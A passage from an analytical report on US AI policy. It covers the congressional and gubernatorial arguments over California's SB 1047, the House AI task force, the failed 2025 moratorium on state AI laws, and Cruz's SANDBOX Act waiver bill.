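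Her broader point is harder to dismiss. The bill relied on "reasonable care", a standard that courts use throughout negligence law, and told courts to consider, among other things, how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of its rivals. This would have let the standard rise as testing improved, but a developer could not have been sure that its tests were good enough until a court had ruled on them. Wiener thought that anyone who waited for complete clarity would never legislate. He could have added that poor tests are also a reason for caution, because a test that misses a dangerous ability falsely reassures anyone who relies on it.

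The House members also questioned whether the dangers were real. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reported their complaint that the bill was skewed towards "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation and deepfakes. Cruz shared their doubts about catastrophe but disagreed with Lofgren about present harms. She listed discrimination among the risks that deserved attention, while his amendment to S. 4178 would have limited federal advice on preventing it.

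Wiener replied that California considers bills one at a time, and he listed nine others on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. The complaint was therefore fair about SB 1047 but not about the legislature as a whole. On catastrophic risk, he quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens. This was a forecast, and Lofgren was right that nobody had yet recorded such a harm.

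Lofgren and Eshoo had a better argument about weapons. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make them, which would work whatever model the maker used, including a foreign one. But such rules would do nothing about cyberattacks, which SB 1047 also covered and which require no laboratory.

### Open models and the "kill switch"

Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models, because the bill would hold them liable when someone else misused one. She also objected to the shutdown requirement, which she called a kill switch. She wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time.

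The shutdown duty applied only to training and to copies "controlled by a developer", so it would not have threatened a start-up that had downloaded an open model. Start-ups that pay to use a closed model over the internet already depend on a supplier who can cut them off.

Her point about liability was stronger. The bill required developers to consider, before releasing a model, what people might later do to it, including removing its safeguards. Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, replied to the House members in *Setting the Record Straight*. In it, Gandhi stressed that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would take over responsibility for it. But removing safeguards can cost far less than that, as Bengio had warned the Senate in 2023. The bill's final text is also muddled. Read literally, its definition of a "derivative" excludes copies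 fine-tuned for less than $10 million, even though another clause requires developers to test for the risks of any modification.

A company would probably have had to keep a model closed if it could help someone make a weapon after its safeguards were removed. Bengio, who supported the bill, would have seen this as its purpose. Lofgren cited a federal report from July 2024 that advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet. If that report was right about the models of 2024, SB 1047 would have prevented few open releases at first, because it forbade only unreasonable risks. The burden on open developers would have grown as models became more dangerous.

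Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that developers would be more cautious than the law required. He told Roll Call that the bill amounted to telling people never to produce raw materials that somebody might make into something dangerous. His concern is plausible, since a company earns little directly from giving a model away and might not accept even a small legal risk to do so.

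Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that the bill could entrench the largest companies, because if only a few firms had to comply, those firms might gain influence over the regulators. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, which does not fit this theory very well, since companies do not usually fight a law that they expect to protect them from competition.

### Would companies leave California?

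Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. She noted that Meta had recently decided not to release advanced models in Europe because of the rules there.

Moving a headquarters out of California would have achieved little, because the bill's definition of a developer has no geographical limit. Wiener explained that the duties would apply to any company doing business in the state. Meta's example was better evidence, because it showed a large company giving up part of a market. But Meta could withhold a model from Europe and still sell advertising there. On Wiener's reading, a developer that wanted to avoid SB 1047 would have had to stop doing business altogether in California, then the world's fifth-largest economy.

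OpenAI had also warned that companies might leave California. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called this a "tired argument" that the industry had also used against the state's data privacy law. Companies stayed after that law passed. This is a useful precedent, but only one, and companies may react differently to a law that holds them responsible for what strangers do with their products. Neither side had an estimate of how many companies or releases the state might lose.

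### Waiting for Congress

Several of the House members' objections would also have applied to a federal version of SB 1047, but the members also argued that states should not regulate frontier models. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that they had often defended California's laws from federal preemption, including its privacy laws and special powers over air pollution. They thought AI was different because it crosses national borders, so the federal government would have to negotiate rules with other countries. They also wanted to protect America's lead over China, which "is by no means guaranteed".

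This was a Democratic version of the innovation argument. Like Cruz, its proponents feared China and worried about burdens on small firms, but they wanted a federal law, preferably one about discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that were already happening. Khanna, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, came closer to Cruz's position. He warned that SB 1047 would punish entrepreneurs, according to Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps*.

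Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He wrote that, apart from the law to ban TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". Gandhi urged the House members to focus on a federal bill covering the same risks, which could override California's. SB 1047 would not have prevented Congress from doing so, because it provided that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. If Congress did nothing, however, the California law might have become the national standard in practice.

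### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. First, a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Second, the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

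These reasons are in tension, since the first implies that the bill covered too little and the second that it covered too much. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom thought the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two reasons are compatible if Newsom wanted to regulate uses rather than models, as IBM had suggested to the Senate in 2023. But then his first concern is hard to address, because a law about uses would miss a small model that is good at designing pathogens.

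It is unclear how much the members of Congress influenced Newsom. He did not mention their letter. Like them, he wanted rules based on evidence, and he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he rejected their argument for leaving the issue to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe.

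Newsom asked a group of experts led by Li, an opponent of the bill, to help design new guardrails. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which did not include the outside audits. Lofgren praised the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level and said Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance".

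### The House task force

The main sign of progress in the House was a task force that its leaders had set up in February 2024, which Pelosi had cited in her statement. Jay Obernolte chaired it with Ted Lieu as co-chair, and its 24 members, including Eshoo, were drawn equally from the two parties. The group met with more than 100 experts and published a 273-page report on 17 December, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations.

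The report's two main ideas about regulation were that Congress should proceed in small steps and regulate AI by sector, according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024). Bank regulators, for example, would deal with AI in lending. Existing agencies know their fields, and Congress would not have to create a new agency. The task force also advised lawmakers to ask whether AI had created a new problem or only a new version of an old one, a principle that the law firm Steptoe lists first in its summary. If a landlord illegally rejects tenants because of their race, it may not matter much whether a clerk or a program made the decision.

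The case for small steps was that the technology was changing quickly and Congress could learn as it went. In Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases 'Blueprint' for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024), Lieu said the task force report would help America lead in innovation and have "appropriate guardrails to protect Americans". Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* quotes the report as naming a "thriving innovation ecosystem" and light-touch regulation as American strengths worth keeping.

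Frontier models fit badly into this scheme because, as Hirono had pointed out in 2023, they have no single use. If a chatbot helps someone plan an attack on a power grid, the agency that regulates power companies has no authority over the company that trained the chatbot. None of the report's 15 chapters was about frontier models or catastrophic risk, and the report proposed no equivalent of SB 1047's requirements that developers test a model before release and withhold it if it is dangerous.

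The task force found little evidence so far to justify restricting open models, a position close to Lofgren's. *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech*, a From the New World piece written from the viewpoint of a group that campaigns for open-source AI, called these findings "excellent" for people building something new.

The report's chapter on preemption mostly explained the options. The task force did not say which state laws Congress should displace or what should replace them, probably because its 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats could not have agreed otherwise. The R Street Institute, which also favored small steps, still found that the report "often spoke in broad generalities and left important details for later".

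### What became of the federal alternative

The House members who opposed SB 1047 supported some federal legislation. Three weeks after her letter to the Assembly's Speaker, Lofgren co-sponsored the House bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law. This was consistent with her view that the science had to come first, since the institute would develop the tests she had found lacking. But the bill placed no duties on developers, and it expired in January 2025.

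Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had welcomed Romney's bill, wrote to Pelosi and others who had asked for the veto of SB 1047. It urged them to lead on the parts of the bill they had said they liked (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). Whistleblower protection was the obvious place to start. A bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act was introduced in 2025, and the R Street Institute thought it could become part of a wider federal law.

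House members were slower to sponsor binding federal duties on frontier developers. Romney's group introduced its bill two days after the task force reported, but that was a Senate effort begun before the dispute over SB 1047. Obernolte did not introduce his FRONTIER Act until 2026. The eight signatories were not entirely to blame, because Democrats were in the minority and could not schedule a vote, and Eshoo and Cárdenas left Congress in January 2025. But all eight knew in August 2024 that Republicans controlled the House, so the federal action they offered as an alternative depended on Republican support. In 2025 Republican leaders took up the case against state AI laws, but the ten-year moratorium they proposed included no federal safety rules to replace those laws.

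## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban to fit the budget rules. He then agreed to cut it to five years to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but the deal ended after about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, and Cruz voted with the majority.

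### From safety to opportunity

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on taking office and signed his own on 23 January 2025. The new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that aim. It also gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The word "safe" appears in the new order only where it cites the title of Biden's.

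Vice President JD Vance took the same message to an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. In his *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit. He argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". As evidence he cited the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, which he said left small firms to pay endless legal costs, risk huge fines or block European users. Evidence about the costs of a privacy law may not apply to a safety rule that covers only a few very large developers.

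Vance said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), but added that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

Neither the order nor the speech could do anything about the states, whose laws only Congress could displace.

### The hearing of 8 May 2025

Cruz titled his first big AI hearing as chairman of the Commerce Committee "Winning the AI Race". The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

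Besides warning about China and praising the 1990s, Cruz argued against Europe's approach. He said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that America's was now more than 50 percent larger. He also said that companies in the European Union received only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups. But he attributed the growth gap to shale oil and gas as well as technology, and the comparison cannot show how much regulation contributed to technology's share of the gap. He said Biden's order had brought the European approach to America and inspired state bills that threatened start-ups with heavy compliance costs.

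His main example of such a bill was California's SB 1047. He told the witnesses that it had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created "a California DMV for AI model registration". In fact, both houses of the legislature had passed it by large margins before Governor Newsom vetoed it, and it would not have required models to be approved by any official.

Cruz then asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. Two years earlier he had asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the hearing as a notable shift in stance for some industry leaders.

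| | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before release | Yes, for models above a certain scale of capability | "Disastrous", if the process was like Europe's |
| Standards | An agency would require specific safety tests | Industry should work them out first; NIST's help is useful but unnecessary |
| Outside testing | Independent audits, as part of licensing | A critical part of OpenAI's own process |

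The two positions are not quite opposites, because in 2023 Altman wanted licences only for systems far more powerful than those then on sale, and in 2025 Cruz had asked him about a heavy-handed process. But Altman did not respond by defending a lighter one. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that some policy was good. He said he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works". His one concrete example was that OpenAI's new products often reached Europe late because of the process models had to go through there.

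OpenAI's circumstances had also changed. By then ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, so delaying a model's release would cost the company much more. The committee's chairman regarded prior approval as a European mistake. These are good reasons to be wary of treating either of Altman's answers as neutral expert advice.

Smith had endorsed licensing in 2023, but now he too warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels". Schatz said he did not think any Democrat was proposing European-style approval. The disagreement was over milder measures. When Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST needed to set standards, Su, Intrator and Smith all said yes. Cruz later said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations.

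The witnesses were closer to Cruz on state laws. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked Altman what a patchwork of them would mean, and he said it would be "quite bad", since he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Intrator objected more specifically that a company might spend an enormous sum on a data centre and then find that the state would not let the company make full use of it. Anyone who owns buildings does face this risk, but it would have been a weak objection to SB 1047, which applied to developers wherever they kept their computers.

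At the end, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support "a 10 year learning period" for the states or some other form of preemption. Altman was not sure what a learning period meant, but said one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". Su wanted a federal approach with "really thoughtful regulation", and Intrator agreed with both. Smith wanted the federal government to be able to lead on matters such as product safety and "pre-release reviews".

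All four supported a federal approach, but none asked Congress to remove state rules without replacing them. Smith had given a reason against this when Todd Young asked him about international standards. He said most large American companies follow Europe's privacy law even at home because the United States never passed a national one. Congress could likewise cancel every state AI law and still leave American developers following European rules.

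### What the House text barred

Less than a week after the hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a moratorium with no federal rules attached. It became part of section 43201 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a reconciliation bill that also contained most of Trump's tax and spending plans. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) provides the text.

The section began by giving the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. It then barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. States could still pass such laws, but *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, a paper by Cantwell's staff for opponents of the moratorium, described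 them as unlikely to do so.

The definitions were very broad. An AI system was any tool that used AI "in whole or in part". An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produced a score, classification or recommendation to influence a human decision. A credit-scoring formula from the 1990s would probably have qualified. The moratorium had no compute threshold, so it treated a law about the world's largest models the same way as a law about software that sets rents.

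There were four conditions under which the text would spare a law or part of one:

1. Its main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to simplify permits and other procedures so that people could adopt AI more easily.
2. It imposed no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule about design, data, documentation or liability. A requirement was acceptable if federal law imposed it, or if a general law imposed it equally on other technology that did a comparable job.
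3. It charged no fee and required no bond, unless the charge was reasonable, based on costs and the same for comparable technology.
4. Breaking it carried a criminal penalty.

The drafters joined the first three conditions with the word "and". Read literally, the text required a law to meet all three, and an ordinary consumer protection law would have failed because its purpose is not to promote AI. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) treated the conditions as separate exemptions. On that reading, the third would have exempted every law that imposed no fee, leaving very little of the moratorium. The drafters probably meant that a law had to meet the third condition and either the first or the second. A later Senate draft moved towards that reading.

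The House added the fourth condition and the reference to interstate commerce shortly before the floor vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

### How particular state laws would have fared

The moratorium would most clearly have blocked frontier safety laws like SB 1047, because safety protocols, tests and audits are all requirements on the design or documentation of AI models, and nothing comparable applies to other software. No state had such a law yet, but New York and Illinois were considering bills. Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Thierer, of the R Street Institute, gave those two bills as examples of the patchwork of state laws they wanted to prevent. They argued that separate reporting duties and audits would quickly become expensive, especially for smaller laboratories. Their concern about multiple laws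 is fair, but their concern about smaller laboratories is weaker for a law like SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

Because the moratorium exempted provisions that carried criminal penalties, a state could have kept provisions of a frontier safety law in force by making it a crime to violate them. The moratorium was meant to relieve companies, but it could therefore have encouraged states to replace fines with prosecutions.

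For deepfakes, too, the type of penalty mattered more than the harm. A prosecutor could still have charged somebody who circulated a fake sexual image of a neighbour, but the neighbour might have lost the right to sue under a state law written for AI images. (The federal Take It Down Act would have applied either way.)

A general law against deceptive advertising would probably have survived the moratorium, because it treats a false claim the same way whether a chatbot or a salesman makes it. Frazier and Thierer advised states to write all their laws like this, which might be hard to do. In one of their own examples, a state could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending" instead of banning AI discrimination in lending. But the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name, so a rule that applied to them and not to human loan officers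 might well have been blocked.

The following table applies the House text to several laws, most of them from Cantwell's paper.

| State law | What it does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI law | Requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems | Unenforceable |
| California's training data law | Makes developers of generative AI publish information about their training data | Unenforceable |
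| Privacy laws in 17 states | Let people opt out of automated profiling, among other rights | Profiling rules at risk; most of the rest enforceable |
| Montana's election deepfake law | Lets candidates sue over undisclosed deepfakes | Unenforceable |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Protects a person's voice from imitation | Uncertain |
| Criminal laws on sexual deepfakes | Punish people who circulate them | Enforceable |
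| General consumer protection laws | Ban deceptive practices by any business | Probably enforceable |

Supporters answered that Congress had limited state regulation before. Frazier and Thierer pointed to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which stopped states from prohibiting telecommunications services, and to a 1998 law against certain internet taxes. Neither law replaced what it displaced with a new federal regime. At his hearing, Cruz had described the 1998 law as a ten-year moratorium, although it originally lasted three years. It was also much narrower than section 43201, because a state that could not tax internet access could still regulate what companies did online.

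The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. It ran to more than 1,000 pages, so the vote is very weak evidence of how many members wanted to stop state AI laws.

### Why the Senate turned to broadband money

In the Senate, the House text faced a problem with the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budgetary provisions out of reconciliation bills. A ban on enforcing state laws does not change federal spending or revenue. The same section gave the Commerce Department the $500 million for new computers, but the department would have received that money whatever the states did.

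According to Frazier and Thierer, supporters replied that a single national market would increase tax revenue by helping the economy grow. By that reasoning, however, almost any economic law is a budget measure, and the Byrd rule would exclude very little. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) noted that Cruz himself had acknowledged that a challenge was possible.

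So on 5 June his committee published a version that tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, through which the federal government was giving states $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. The bill would add $500 million and require states to comply with the moratorium to receive funds. Conditions on federal funding are budget rules. Inside Global Tech explained that the House's blanket ban would likely have broken the Byrd rule and that tying the moratorium to spending helped avoid this problem.

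The change also made the moratorium optional, since a state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money. The pressure to comply depended on the amount at stake. Split evenly among 50 states, $500 million comes to $10 million each, which California could easily have done without. The full $42.45 billion comes to about $850 million each, which very few governors could have refused.

Cruz said that only the new $500 million was at risk, while Cantwell and other Democrats thought the wording put the entire program at risk. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the research group LawAI, thought a court would most likely read the text as the Democrats did.

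Both sides took the matter to the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the rules. She approved the provision on 21 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025). By then the text called the moratorium a "temporary pause", Axios (2025) reported. A few days later she reopened her review because of the confusion over the money, and Cantwell said the sponsors had to rewrite the text, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). The parliamentarian then decided the provision could stay "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", in wording that Senate Democrats published and Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) quoted.

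Cruz declared the issue settled in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, which described the scheme as optional. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that Cantwell was still disputing the wording on 30 June.

If Cruz was right about the money, the provision met the parliamentarian's condition, but companies would still have faced a patchwork of state laws because the states with the most AI laws had the most reason to decline a small grant. If Cantwell was right, the provision might have worked as intended, but it would have broken that condition.

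### The five-year compromise

Blackburn had been one of the plan's leading Republican critics. Tennessee, her state, is home to Nashville's music industry, and its ELVIS Act of 2024 bars people from using AI to imitate a performer's voice without permission. On Sunday 29 June she announced a deal with Cruz. Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) reported that states seeking a share of the $500 million would have to suspend enforcement for five years instead of ten.

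The deal also let states keep enforcing some kinds of law. Engadget's *Moratorium on state AI laws set to pass, with some exemptions* listed laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image or voice. Frontier safety laws fit none of these categories, so a state that took the money would still have had to suspend any it had.

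The exemptions covered a law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), published the same evening, argued that this condition probably defeated the purpose of the exemptions. The burden of the ELVIS Act, for example, falls almost entirely on AI companies, because voice imitation is mostly done with AI, so a court could easily find the burden disproportionate. The paper also argued that a comma before the condition suggested that it applied to every law on the list, not just the last item.

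They thought the new wording might even protect fewer laws than the old. Earlier drafts had exempted generally applicable laws without this test. Now a company could challenge a data protection or facial recognition law by arguing that it placed too heavy a burden on AI. They expected that any company facing enforcement could sue.

The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that the amendment simply gave examples of general laws that the moratorium had never threatened. This reasonably describes what the sponsors intended, but it does not explain why a law that was already safe had to pass a new test. More than 130 organisations made a similar complaint about children's safety laws in a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

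By Monday evening Blackburn had abandoned the deal. She said she and Cruz could not agree on "acceptable language that allows states to protect their citizens from the abuses of AI", according to The Washington Times (2025). She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, also sponsored the amendment.

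Cruz withdrew the compromise. According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, he blamed those who "hated the moratorium", including China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". He did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed it.

### Who objected, and to what

The most prominent objection, made by people in both parties, concerned children's safety and drew on experience with social media. In a statement quoted by the left-leaning Center for American Progress (2025), Blackburn warned that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Markey celebrated the vote as a refusal to "sell out our kids and local communities" (Senator Markey's office, *After Weeks of Markey Raising the Alarm, Senate Strikes AI Moratorium*,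 2025). Cochrane (2025) objected on behalf of workers as well as children in a Fox News opinion piece, *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*.

Artists had a narrower complaint, which Blackburn also took up, that the House text threatened Tennessee's ELVIS Act. It was unclear whether it did. LawAI pointed out that the act bans imitation by any technical means and so looks like a general law, although Tennessee obviously passed it because of AI.

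State officials objected to losing their powers. Legislators from both parties and all 50 states signed a letter against the moratorium. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) described the letter as showing a shared determination to govern AI well. The guide also mentioned a possible constitutional challenge under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, relied instead on Congress's constitutional power over commerce between states. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," he told Fortune (2025).

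Republicans were divided over the moratorium because many wanted light regulation but also wanted states to govern themselves and distrusted large technology companies, particularly with children. Moreno felt some of this conflict himself. At the May hearing he had told Altman that Congress did not want to overregulate but "can't repeat the mistakes of the internet and social media era". Democrats were not completely united either. Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado, supported the moratorium even though it would have blocked his own state's AI law.

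The fear of losing broadband money came mainly from Cantwell and other Democrats, but it did not depend on any view about AI. Even a senator who thought all state AI laws were foolish could have worried that such a law would cause rural households to lose their internet connections.

Catastrophic risk, the objection most relevant to frontier models, was a much smaller part of the opposition. In their statements, Blackburn, Cantwell and Markey stressed consumers, children, artists and communities. Cantwell's four-page list of endangered laws includes rent-setting software and political advertisements but no frontier safety law, partly because no state had one. The vote still mattered for frontier models because Newsom signed California's SB 53 that September, and under Cruz's text the state would have had to choose between enforcing it and taking the federal money.

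### Why the vote was 99 to 1

The Senate adopted the amendment shortly after four in the morning on 1 July, during a long series of votes on the budget bill. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) records the result. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep the provision.

The margin greatly overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz had devised the broadband version and defended it until the day before the vote, so his vote to strike it cannot mean he had changed his mind about state laws. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the provision was probably going to lose anyway. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove it, they needed only four Republicans, and they already had Blackburn and Collins. Other Republicans who favoured preemption had little reason to go on record against protecting children when the provision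 was likely to fail.

They also needed to pass the larger bill. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that some conservative Republicans had been uncomfortable voting for Trump's bill with the AI provision in it. Removing the provision took away that difficulty. Later that day, the bill passed the Senate only because Vance broke a tie.

The amendment's own sponsors did not oppose all preemption. They were open to national rules but objected to removing the states' protections before Congress had supplied its own. Blackburn said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's online safety and privacy, and she doubted that it would act soon. "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate. Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget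 Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the result would let senators work together on "a new federal framework".

The vote therefore left room for a bargain in which Congress would replace some state laws with federal ones. Supporters of preemption began to explore this option that November.

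## Two opposite bills of September 2025: waivers and mandatory testing

Ten weeks after the Senate voted down the moratorium, Ted Cruz introduced a bill to let companies that use AI apply for exemptions from federal rules. Less than three weeks later, Josh Hawley, a fellow Republican, and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to require the developers of the largest models to take part in government tests. A year later, neither bill had reached a committee vote, and hacking by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) led Hawley and Blumenthal to demand a vote on theirs.

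### The AI Action Plan and Cruz's framework

On 23 July 2025 the White House published the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), explained it to a Commerce subcommittee on 10 September. The plan had three pillars, innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). Trump signed an executive order for each pillar on the day the plan was published. One directed agencies to avoid buying "woke" AI, another sped up permits for data centres, and a third promoted exports of American chips, models and applications. Kratsios thought the export programme was probably one of the plan's most important actions. He warned that if other countries did not build on American technology, they would build on an adversary's.

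The plan was a list of recommendations, and Kratsios agreed with Cruz that the executive branch could do only so much without Congress. One recommendation was that agencies not direct AI funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations", which resembled the Senate's version of the moratorium that had failed three weeks before the plan. But the plan also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked who would decide which laws were prudent, and Kratsios said agency heads would. Peters then asked him to promise that Michigan would not lose money for its laws against AI-made sexual images and political deepfakes. Kratsios replied that he did not control the agencies' budgets.

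The plan also recommended regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under temporary waivers of existing rules. Kratsios gave the example of a drone programme from Trump's first term, in which companies flew drones under relaxed rules. He said the data they collected had allowed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write a new rule on flights beyond the operator's sight.

Cruz released a policy framework at the same hearing. It had five aims: speed up innovation, protect free speech, prevent a patchwork of state laws, stop AI-enabled fraud, and defend human dignity. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, summed up his priorities as deregulation. That is fair to most of the framework, but stopping fraud and defending dignity could require new restrictions. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* pointed out that the framework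 was not a bill. Cruz introduced the framework's first piece of legislation, the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), that day.

### How a waiver would work

Almost any business could apply for a waiver. Under the text in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an applicant must be subject to federal jurisdiction and have a business in the United States, or plan to set one up. Its product need only use AI "in whole or in part", and a production method that uses AI also qualifies. The bill has no compute threshold or company size limit, so frontier developers, banks and farms could all apply.

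The applicant could ask for relief from any federal agency's rules or guidance, but not from requirements that Congress has written into statute or from state laws. The AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* nevertheless describes the bill as one of several that "function as a moratorium" on state rules. That description fits the aims of Cruz's framework but not S. 2750, which only has OSTP coordinate with the states' own sandboxes.

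A company would apply to OSTP for a waiver, and OSTP would send the application to each agency whose rules the waiver would cover. The agency would weigh the benefits, which could include making the applicant's own business more efficient, against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive practices. It would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If it missed the deadline, OSTP would presume that it did not object.

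If the agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP's director, who could grant the waiver over the agency's objections. The director could also apply for a waiver himself if he thought it would advance AI, and any company could then ask to use it. This might help small firms that could not afford to prepare their own full application. But the director also appears to judge any appeal in these cases, so he would decide whether his own response to the agency was adequate.

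A waiver would last two years. The company could renew it four times, for ten years in all, and the director would have to approve each renewal unless circumstances had changed or the company had broken the waiver's terms. Cruz's speech at the hearing mentioned only the first two years. The programme would close 12 years after it opened.

The bill would require a company to sign an agreement on how it will limit the risks before using a waiver. The company would have to report any harm to consumers within 72 hours. It would also have to tell customers that the product is temporary and, if applicable, that it is still being tested and may not work as intended. Customers could still sue for actual damages. If the company broke the agreement, it would have at least 30 days to correct the breach before the director could revoke the waiver.

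According to the bill's official text, Congress would receive an annual report on the waivers, including how many people they affected and any harm they caused. OSTP would also send Congress a yearly list of rules to repeal or amend, and a resolution to make those changes would move quickly. A committee that did not act on the resolution within ten legislative days would lose control of it, and the House would debate it for only two hours. Senators could not filibuster the decision to take it up, but the bill sets no time limit on the Senate debate that follows, so ending that debate might still take 60 votes.

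A waiver for one company could therefore lead to the repeal of a rule for everyone. This makes sense if the trial shows that the rule was unnecessary, but the director may also recommend repealing a rule "for any reason", even if no one has tested the effects of removing it.

### The dispute over the sandbox

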